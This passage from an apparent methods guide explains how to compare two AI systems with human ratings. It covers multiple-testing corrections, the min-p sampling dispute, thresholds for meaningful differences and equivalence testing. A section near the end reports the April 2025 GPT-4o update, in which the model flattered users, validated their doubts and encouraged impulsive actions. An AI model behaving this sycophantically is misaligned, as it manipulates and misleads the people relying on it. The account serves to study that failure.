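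Keeping the groups together made significant results harder to get. In a collection of social media comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose two- to fivefold, depending on the measure. For the average distance from people's ratings, the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. For accuracy, defined as matching the raters' most common label, one rating per comment was best either way. In two other collections, the best number for accuracy was 40 or 100, so these figures are a poor basis for a general rule.

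| | What the comparison measures | Tracks raters across items? | Best use of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Difference between systems' ratings | Yes | More raters per item, at extra cost |
| Steen and Markert | Difference between systems' ratings | Yes | Many raters, one per item |
| Homan and colleagues | Distance from people's ratings | No | Up to 100 ratings per item for most measures |
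| Pandita and colleagues | Distance from people's ratings | Yes | More ratings in total, and often more per item |

#### What this means for A and B

The evaluator wants to know which system people rate higher on average, so Steen and Markert's advice fits best. In the original study, three people scored both systems' answers to 100 questions, which gave 600 ratings. With the same number of ratings, 30 people could each score both systems' answers to 10 questions that no one else scores, which would cover 300 questions.

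With the standard deviations used above, the standard error from the questions would be 1.2 / √300, or 0.069. The faulty analysis of the original study gave the same figure, but here it is valid because the 300 questions are all different. The raters would add 0.15 / √30, or 0.027. The combined standard error would be 0.075, well below the earlier 0.125, and the only extra work would be writing more questions and recruiting more people.

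This still isn't enough to detect a gap of 0.105 reliably. For 80% power with this design, the evaluator would need about 1,184 questions, 118 raters and 2,368 ratings. The design with 1,152 questions and three ratings per answer needs 6,912 ratings for the same power.

With only one rating per answer, the evaluator can't check whether raters agree. Having three people score the answers to 30 of the questions would be enough to reveal serious confusion about a dimension. But low agreement on single answers doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison. In Steen and Markert's study, raters agreed poorly about how coherent each summary was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22), but when Steen and Markert split the data into halves with different raters and articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. The five sources of summaries differed by up to 1.7 points on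 a seven-point scale, so average scores may not be as stable for systems as close as A and B.

### Testing five dimensions

An evaluator who compares A and B on relevance, interpretation, domain knowledge, logic and clarity runs five tests, any of which could show a difference by chance. If the systems are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Scores on different dimensions usually rise and fall together, which lowers this probability somewhat.

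The simplest safeguard is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.01 instead of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good.

In the invented study, the largest gap was 0.25 points, for domain knowledge. If its standard error is 0.12, counting only the variation between questions, the p-value is 0.037. That would be significant for a single comparison, but not after correcting for picking the largest of five gaps.

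With the correction, keeping 80% power takes about 50% more questions. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the dimensions are closely related. An evaluator can avoid it by naming one main comparison before seeing any results. An evaluator who had named domain knowledge in writing beforehand could report the 0.037 as significant and treat the other four dimensions as background. Choosing domain knowledge afterwards, because it had the largest gap, would not justify skipping the correction.

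The right test also depends on the claim. Claiming that A is better on at least one dimension requires a correction for multiple tests, because any of the five could come out significant by chance. It is much harder to show that A is better on every dimension, since all five tests must be significant, but no correction is needed. The gap of 0.02 for relevance would be too small to support that claim.

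### The min-p dispute

A public argument about min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, involved several of these problems. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. *Basic sampling* can choose any of them. *Top-p* keeps only the most likely candidates, just enough of them to reach a total probability such as 90%. *Min-p* drops every candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's. If the fraction is 0.05 and the most likely candidate has a probability of 60%, min-p drops every candidate below 3%. Raising the temperature, a separate setting, makes unlikely words more common, so the text is more varied but less coherent.

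*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents min-p as a way to keep text both good and varied at high temperatures. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

In the human evaluation, a model wrote short stories at three temperatures, with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" version of each method. Participants read three stories per method in each of the six conditions and scored each set of three from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Of 70 participants, 54 passed the attention checks. The version of the paper the conference's reviewers read stated that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and that the difference was significant.

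#### The reanalysis

According to Schaeffer's blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), the criticism began with a Stanford student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that he could make any method win by choosing which results to show. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then went through the published data in a paper of the same name.

They found that participants had also scored basic sampling, and that the paper didn't mention these scores, which made up a third of the data. The original researchers also told them that the significant result came from a single test on all the conditions combined. Such a test can show that min-p scored higher on average, but not that it did so in every setting.

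Combining the conditions mattered a great deal. The table gives min-p's average lead, calculated from the mean scores in the revised paper.

| Min-p's lead, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Over top-p | Over basic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity conditions | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| High diversity conditions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Most of min-p's advantage over top-p came from the low diversity conditions, where top-p kept only enough words to reach a total probability of 10%. That often left only one word to choose from, and participants rated the resulting stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Basic sampling did slightly better than min-p in the same conditions, but readers of the original version couldn't have known this.

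Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the high diversity conditions separately. This was reasonable because min-p is supposed to help most at high diversity, and the original researchers had called the low diversity settings "quite experimental". They compared min-p with two other methods at three temperatures, for both quality and diversity, which made 12 tests. Five were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so after a Bonferroni correction: the comparison with basic sampling for quality at the highest temperature.

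They also tested the claim of consistent superiority by requiring all 12 results to be significant. The weakest had a p-value of 0.378, so the claim failed by a wide margin. All 12 differences did favour min-p, which is consistent with a small real advantage. But this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the same people and the same min-p stories appear in several of the comparisons.

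The original paper also reported that, in their comments, participants often described min-p's stories as more coherent and creative. But when Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the comments, they found that more people named basic sampling as their favourite than named min-p, and min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. One participant wrote that basic sampling "was more engaging, it aroused my curiosity". Schaeffer and colleagues already doubted the paper when they sorted the comments, but they published their labels so that others can check them.

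It isn't clear why the comments favoured basic sampling when min-p tended to score slightly higher. Schaeffer speculates that people saw the methods differently at the end, once they could look back over all the stories.

#### The original researchers' response

Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper after the conference accepted it, and in the new version they thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions. They added the scores for basic sampling to the results table. In the results section, they now claim advantages over top-p "especially at higher temperatures" rather than across all settings, and describe the participants' comments as "varied". But in the conclusion they still state that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer objects that nobody reviewed these changes, and that the public comment in which the researchers acknowledged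 some of them was misleading and incomplete.

Nguyen and colleagues' strongest argument is that the software in the first study applied the temperature setting after min-p or top-p had dropped the unlikely words, which weakens the effect of both methods. If so, the study was a poor test of min-p, and one would expect small differences. They ran a second study with the steps in the intended order, more carefully vetted participants, complete stories and less extreme settings for top-p. They report that it reinforced their findings.

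Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. They found that in the second study, min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others, so a writer who wants the best stories would gain nothing from it. But a writer who needs a high temperature might still benefit, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of an advantage at high temperatures. They also believe that one of min-p's averages, reported as 7.80, should be 5.80.

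Nguyen and colleagues also had a language model judge the writing, and the same argument applies to its judgments. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01%, not 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07%, not 50.43%). The revised table uses the higher figure for top-p. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, so these figures don't show that either method is better.

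Both sides' tests of the human scores account for the choice of participants but treat the stories as fixed, a weakness the critics don't discuss. The original study is the reverse of the one for A and B, with 54 raters but only three stories per method in each condition, and every participant read the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the diversity scores, but it applies to quality too. More participants could show more precisely how people rate these stories, but not whether min-p would score higher with new ones. Even the one result that remained significant after correction may depend on which six stories the model wrote.

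## Is the difference large enough to matter?

With enough questions, an evaluator can detect almost any difference between two systems, including one that no user would care about. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests what language models can report about their own computation, using more than 11,000 paired trials. The paper points out that with so much data, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant.

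Suppose the evaluator repeats the invented study of A and B with 576 questions and again finds that A leads by 0.105 points. If we count only the variation between questions, the standard error is now 0.0375, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.18. A's lead is probably real, but a buyer still can't tell from this result whether A is worth a higher price.

A difference is large enough to matter if it would change the decision. The evaluator has to choose the *smallest difference that matters* before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a number that gives the preferred answer.

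### How medical researchers set thresholds

Doctors who measure pain or quality of life with questionnaires face the same problem. A large trial can show that a drug improves the average score without showing that patients feel any better. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* therefore distinguishes the smallest change a questionnaire can detect from the smallest change that is important.

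The usual definition of an important difference, from 1989, is the smallest difference that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment if side effects and cost were no obstacle. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies that tried to estimate this difference. Of these, 41 used an *anchor*, a second measure that is easier to interpret than the score. The anchor was most often the patients' own report of whether they had improved.

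For example, people with back pain can mark its intensity on a line 100 millimetres long. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients start to call themselves "slightly better" instead of "equal" when their mark has moved about 9 millimetres, so researchers use that as the smallest difference that matters.

The other common method uses only the spread of the scores. Researchers take a fraction of the standard deviation, typically 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, and treat any smaller difference as unimportant. This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't take into account which differences matter to patients.

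The methods can produce very different thresholds. For one widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, Mouelhi and colleagues found thresholds from 0.01 to 0.39 among patients with joint, muscle and back disorders alone. They recommend relying mainly on anchors, using the spread of scores as supporting evidence, and trying several methods to see whether the conclusion changes.

The psychologists Anvari and Lakens applied the method to mood in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*. They had 775 people rate their feelings from 1 to 5 twice, a few days apart. The second time, people also reported whether they felt more positive than before, less positive or the same, and likewise for negative feelings.

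People who felt "a little more" positive raised their scores by only 0.08 points on average. But the scores of people who felt "the same" fell by 0.18, perhaps because people tend to give higher scores the first time they fill in a questionnaire. The 0.26-point difference between the two groups is the better estimate of a change people notice. The other three estimates, for feeling less positive and for feeling more or less negative, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4.

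Anvari and Lakens advise against borrowing these numbers for a five-point clarity scale. They want researchers to estimate the threshold for their own measure and population. Even a threshold estimated this way may not transfer well. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, found that such thresholds often depend on how large the changes were in the study that produced them.

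### Thresholds for A and B

Anvari and Lakens also describe a version for comparing two things, such as photographs of faces, and it suits pairs of answers. Raters first score each answer separately. Later they see the answers in pairs and say whether the two are "about the same" or one is "a little better" or "much better". The evaluator then checks how far apart the earlier scores were for the pairs where raters called one answer a little better.

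Suppose that difference is 0.5 points in a pilot, and zero for pairs that raters call about the same. These figures describe single pairs of answers, while the gap between A and B is an average over many questions, so the evaluator still has to decide how often A's answer should be better. If switching to A is worthwhile only when its answers are a little better on at least half of the questions and equal on the rest, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 points.

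Here are some other ways to get a threshold. All the findings are invented.

| Tied to | Finding | Decision | Threshold | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | Answers that people call "a little better" score 0.5 points higher. | A must be a little better on half of the questions. | 0.25 | People may prefer a wrong answer that reads well. |
| Correction time | An answer rated one point lower takes an editor four minutes longer to fix. | Saving a minute per answer would pay for the switch. | 0.25 | An editor spends no time on errors that nobody notices. |
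| Willingness to use the answer | For each extra point, 20% more people would send the answer to a customer unchanged. | A must raise that share by 10 percentage points. | 0.50 | What people say they would use may differ from what they use. |
| Spread of scores | The standard deviation is 0.90. | A must lead by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. | 0.18 to 0.45 | The fraction has no connection with anyone's needs. |

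A threshold based on the spread also becomes more lenient when a study is worse. If careless raters push the standard deviation from 0.90 to 1.20, a threshold of half a standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.60. Researchers who use this method tend to justify it by convention. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions written by language models with real ones, uses 0.2 standard deviations because researchers conventionally regard anything smaller as trivial, and because 0.1 would have required an impractically large sample. Neither reason is based on what a teacher needs from an exam question.

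Correction time is probably the best anchor for a company that edits its answers before sending them, because it converts directly into money. For a chatbot whose answers nobody edits, overall choice is more relevant. The evaluator should check that the chosen anchor correlates with the scores. In the mood study, people's reported change correlated with the change in their scores at 0.47 for positive feelings and 0.42 for negative ones, slightly below the 0.5 that some researchers recommend.

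The people who will use the systems can also discuss and agree on a threshold. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) found that most of 57 memory researchers could name a smallest effect worth caring about once they had suitable background material. Riesthuis and colleagues also propose a procedure for reaching consensus on that effect size.

For A and B, the evaluator writes down 0.25 as the main threshold before the study starts and plans to check whether the conclusion would change at 0.18 or 0.50.

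### How stable is "a little better"?

The anchor assumes that people who call one answer a little better really prefer it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people stick to such judgments. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

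| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between the first two rows is expected, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. Some of the people who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Still, people failed to repeat about a third of their choices, even though the researchers had selected these pairs because the responses differed substantially. Preferences between answers as similar as those of A and B might be even less stable.

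The researchers then tested their program only on the pairs with a "much better" judgment. Using only those pairs makes sense for teaching a program from clear examples, but it would discard much of the evidence in a comparison of A and B. Even if slight preferences are partly random, the randomness can average out over hundreds of pairs, as long as it doesn't favour one system.

Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often make up an opinion on the spot because the rating form requires one. They cite research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many of their answers changed almost at random.

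Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on existing collections of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows how much a result can depend on raters who contradict themselves, though it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

People disagree more about harm than about facts such as the boiling point of water. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A's answer 75% of the time has a real but weak preference. They are more worried about choices that depend on the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

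An evaluator can check whether "a little better" judgments are consistent by showing raters some pairs again a few days later, with the order reversed. If raters repeat those judgments no more often than chance, the evaluator should use a different anchor, such as correction time.

### Calibrating against many systems

Machine translation researchers usually compare systems by computer-calculated scores, and for years they argued about how large a difference in those scores had to be to be meaningful. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) collected 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had also evaluated. For each size of score difference, they calculated how often the score and the people agreed on which system was better.

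The table shows the difference needed for two of the scores. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. CometKiwi is a program trained to estimate quality without a human translation.

| Agreement with people | BLEU difference | CometKiwi difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

An improvement of one BLEU point therefore matches people's judgment less than two-thirds of the time. Kocmi and colleagues also show why statistical significance can't replace this kind of table. As they tested the same two systems on more sentences, the p-value kept falling while the score difference stayed roughly the same.

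The meaning of a score difference depends on which systems are compared. A difference of 2 BLEU points matched human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the systems. Almost none of the systems were based on large language models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

To build a similar table, a company that regularly tests chatbots could group its past comparisons by the gap in mean rating and count how often users preferred the higher-rated system in each group. Few companies have the 300 pairs of systems that Kocmi and colleagues used for each point on their curve, but even 30 pairs would show whether a gap of 0.1 has predicted users' preferences at all. The table would show how reliably people notice a gap, which isn't quite the same as how much they care about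 it.

### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two systems are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal. Almost all of them based the claim only on a nonsignificant result.

*Equivalence testing* turns the usual test around. It starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter and checks whether the data can rule that out. For A and B, with a threshold of 0.25, it consists of two tests:

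1. Can the data rule out that A is better by 0.25 points or more?
2. Can the data rule out that B is better by 0.25 points or more?

If one test shows that the gap is above −0.25 and another shows that it is below 0.25, both at the 5% level, the evaluator can treat the systems as equivalent for practical purposes. The evaluator can get the same result by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% outside the interval on its own side.

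With 576 questions, the 90% interval is 0.105 ± 1.645 × 0.0375, or about 0.04 to 0.17. The whole interval is above 0 and below 0.25, so A's lead is detectable but too small to matter by the evaluator's standard. This combination is one of four possible outcomes, though people sometimes find it contradictory.

| Invented result | 95% interval | 90% interval | Detectable? | Shown to be below 0.25? |
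|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.105, 100 questions | −0.07 to 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.253 | no | no |
| Gap of 0.105, 576 questions | 0.03 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.17 | yes | yes |
| Gap of 0.02, 576 questions | −0.05 to 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.08 | no | yes |
| Gap of 0.30, 576 questions | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.36 | yes | no |

The first row is the original study. It could neither detect a difference nor rule out one that matters, so the question is still open. In the last row, A is clearly ahead, but the true gap could still be slightly below the threshold.

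These intervals don't include the variation between raters. If the same three people had rated all 576 questions, the standard error would be 0.094 and the 90% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.26, so the result would be undecided again. With 32 raters, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.18 and the conclusion would not change.

An evaluator can also work out in advance how many questions an equivalence test needs. With a threshold of 0.25 and enough raters that the variation between them is negligible, about 111 questions give 80% power if the systems are equal. If A is ahead by 0.105, the same power takes about 240 questions, because the true gap is closer to the threshold.

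Sometimes the need for a threshold comes up too late, when the results are already known. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer language models that use software tools, handled this well. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points after the main results had been seen. The study ran the test, used a stricter significance level because it was making five such claims, and labelled the result exploratory.

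*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data would support instead of choosing a threshold. For A and B with 576 questions, that margin is 0.105 + 1.645 × 0.0375, or 0.17. Readers can compare this number with their own threshold, and a reader whose threshold is as low as 0.18 would conclude that the rating gap is too small to matter.

### Accuracy needs its own threshold

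The equivalence test shows that the rating gap between A and B is too small to matter, but acting on this result alone would be a bad mistake. B gives 21 more wrong answers per 100 questions than A, or about 121 more over 576 questions, and these account for the whole rating gap.

Raters in the invented study take off an average of half a point for a wrong answer, so a rating gap of 0.25 corresponds to an accuracy gap of 50 percentage points. Under a threshold of 0.25, which seemed reasonable for ratings, a system that is right 90% of the time would count as equivalent to one that is right 45% of the time.

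Lowering the rating threshold is a poor way to catch differences in accuracy. To catch a gap of 5 percentage points, the evaluator would need a threshold of 0.025, and detecting a rating difference that small would take about 10,000 questions. Even then, a slightly friendlier style could cancel out that difference. Marking the answers against a key is far easier.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) shows how an equivalence test can miss a fault that people would see if asked about it. Ten professional translators scored Korean translations from 0 to 100, passage by passage, with the whole document on screen. Some documents came from a single system. Others combined passages that could each come from a different system, so the text was no longer coherent.

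The coherent documents scored 86.1 on average and the patchworks 86.9. Kim and colleagues had set an equivalence margin of 3 points in advance, and with 18,420 judgments across all conditions, the scores passed the equivalence test easily. But when three raters compared matching coherent and patchwork passages and had to choose which read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

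Kim and colleagues conclude that "what is blind is the protocol, not the annotator". The translators scored one passage at a time, and the form had no place to record that the passages didn't fit together. The second test asked about consistency directly, so it doesn't show how much ordinary readers would mind the inconsistency. But it shows that two sets of texts can be equivalent on a scale and still differ obviously in a way the scale doesn't cover. The five dimensions can also miss differences in correctness.

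The threshold for accuracy should be based on the cost of a wrong answer. *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome*, a guide for medical trials, describes a similar method that weighs the benefit of a treatment against what a health service is willing to pay for it. In an invented example, a help desk sends 1,000 answers a month. System A costs €400 a month more than System B, and each wrong answer costs about €8 in staff time. A must give at least 50 fewer wrong answers a month than B to cover its extra cost, so the threshold is 5 percentage points. For answers about drug doses, the threshold would be much lower because a wrong answer could do far more harm.

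In the original study with 100 questions, the 95% interval for A's lead in accuracy was about 11 to 31 percentage points. The whole interval is above 5 points, so the smaller study was already enough to settle the question that matters most to the help desk.

### When a small average gap matters

An average can also hide a problem serious enough to change the decision on its own. Suppose one in every 100 of B's answers includes advice to clean a drain with bleach and vinegar, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. If raters notice the danger and score that answer 3 points lower, B's mean falls by only 0.03, and it doesn't fall at all if they miss it.

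The evaluator should count dangerous answers separately and decide in advance how many are acceptable. A small study can't show that they never happen. Even if B gave none in response to 100 questions, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

A small average gap can also come from two groups who disagree. If 90% of readers rate A higher by 0.23 points and the other 10% rate B higher by a full point, A leads by 0.107 overall. For a service aimed at everyone, that minority may need a different system. As with the main comparison, the evaluator has to name the groups, such as beginners or people reading in a second language, before seeing any results. Groups do differ in practice; in the HUMAINE study, people's preferences varied with their age.

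Raters' reasons can also make a small gap worth acting on. In the invented comments on clarity, all three raters complained about A's unexplained terms. That fault may lower A's score by only a tenth of a point, but it is worth fixing if an extra sentence in the system's instructions would do it.

Anvari and Lakens acknowledge that even a difference nobody notices can be important. An answer about savings that is wrong by 2% looks as good as a correct one to almost every reader, and some of those readers will lose money by relying on it.

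### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh favorable measurements against the unease of a few testers, and it made the wrong choice. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's unusually frank account of what happened.

The update was for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between responses and usage suggested that they liked it.

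Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had no figure to weigh against the favourable ones. It decided to release the model because the users who had tried it responded positively.

The rollout finished on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the old version.

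The favourable user data probably measured users' approval correctly. People often like a model that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training helped cause the problem. A trial with more users would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the harm.

The testers' comments were the better guide here, but one case doesn't show that testers are usually right. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking a release whenever a tester feels uneasy would block most of them.

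OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. For a smaller evaluation, the most useful step is probably to turn a vague worry into something countable. If a rater writes that system B "agrees with everything", the evaluator can give both systems 50 questions that each contain a false claim and count how often each system accepts the claim.

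### A decision table

The table covers each combination of results, with A as the more accurate system wherever accuracy differs. It uses the thresholds set above, 0.25 points for ratings and 5 percentage points for accuracy. A gap "matters" if its whole interval is beyond the threshold, is "small" if its whole interval is within it, and is "unclear" otherwise.

| | A's lead in accuracy matters | Accuracy gap is small | Accuracy gap is unclear |
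|---|---|---|---|
| **A's lead in ratings matters** | Choose A. | Choose A for its explanations. | Choose A if errors are cheap. Otherwise mark more answers first. |
| **Rating gap is small** | Choose A, and find out why raters missed or forgave B's errors. | Choose by price, speed or the faults named in the reasons. | Mark more answers. More ratings won't help. |
| **B's lead in ratings matters** | Choose A if wrong answers do harm, and use the reasons to improve its writing. | Choose B. | Don't choose B yet. Mark more answers, and check whether B's errors are especially convincing. |
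| **Rating gap is unclear** | Choose A, unless explanations matter more than final answers. | Collect more ratings, with more raters. | Collect more of both, starting with accuracy. |

With 576 questions and enough raters, A and B belong in the second row and first column of the table. The help desk should choose A. A teacher who wants worked explanations and checks every result might reasonably choose B if it is cheaper and most of its errors are slips in the last step. Regardless of the table or a system's averages, the evaluator should reject any system that gives more dangerous answers than they have decided to accept.
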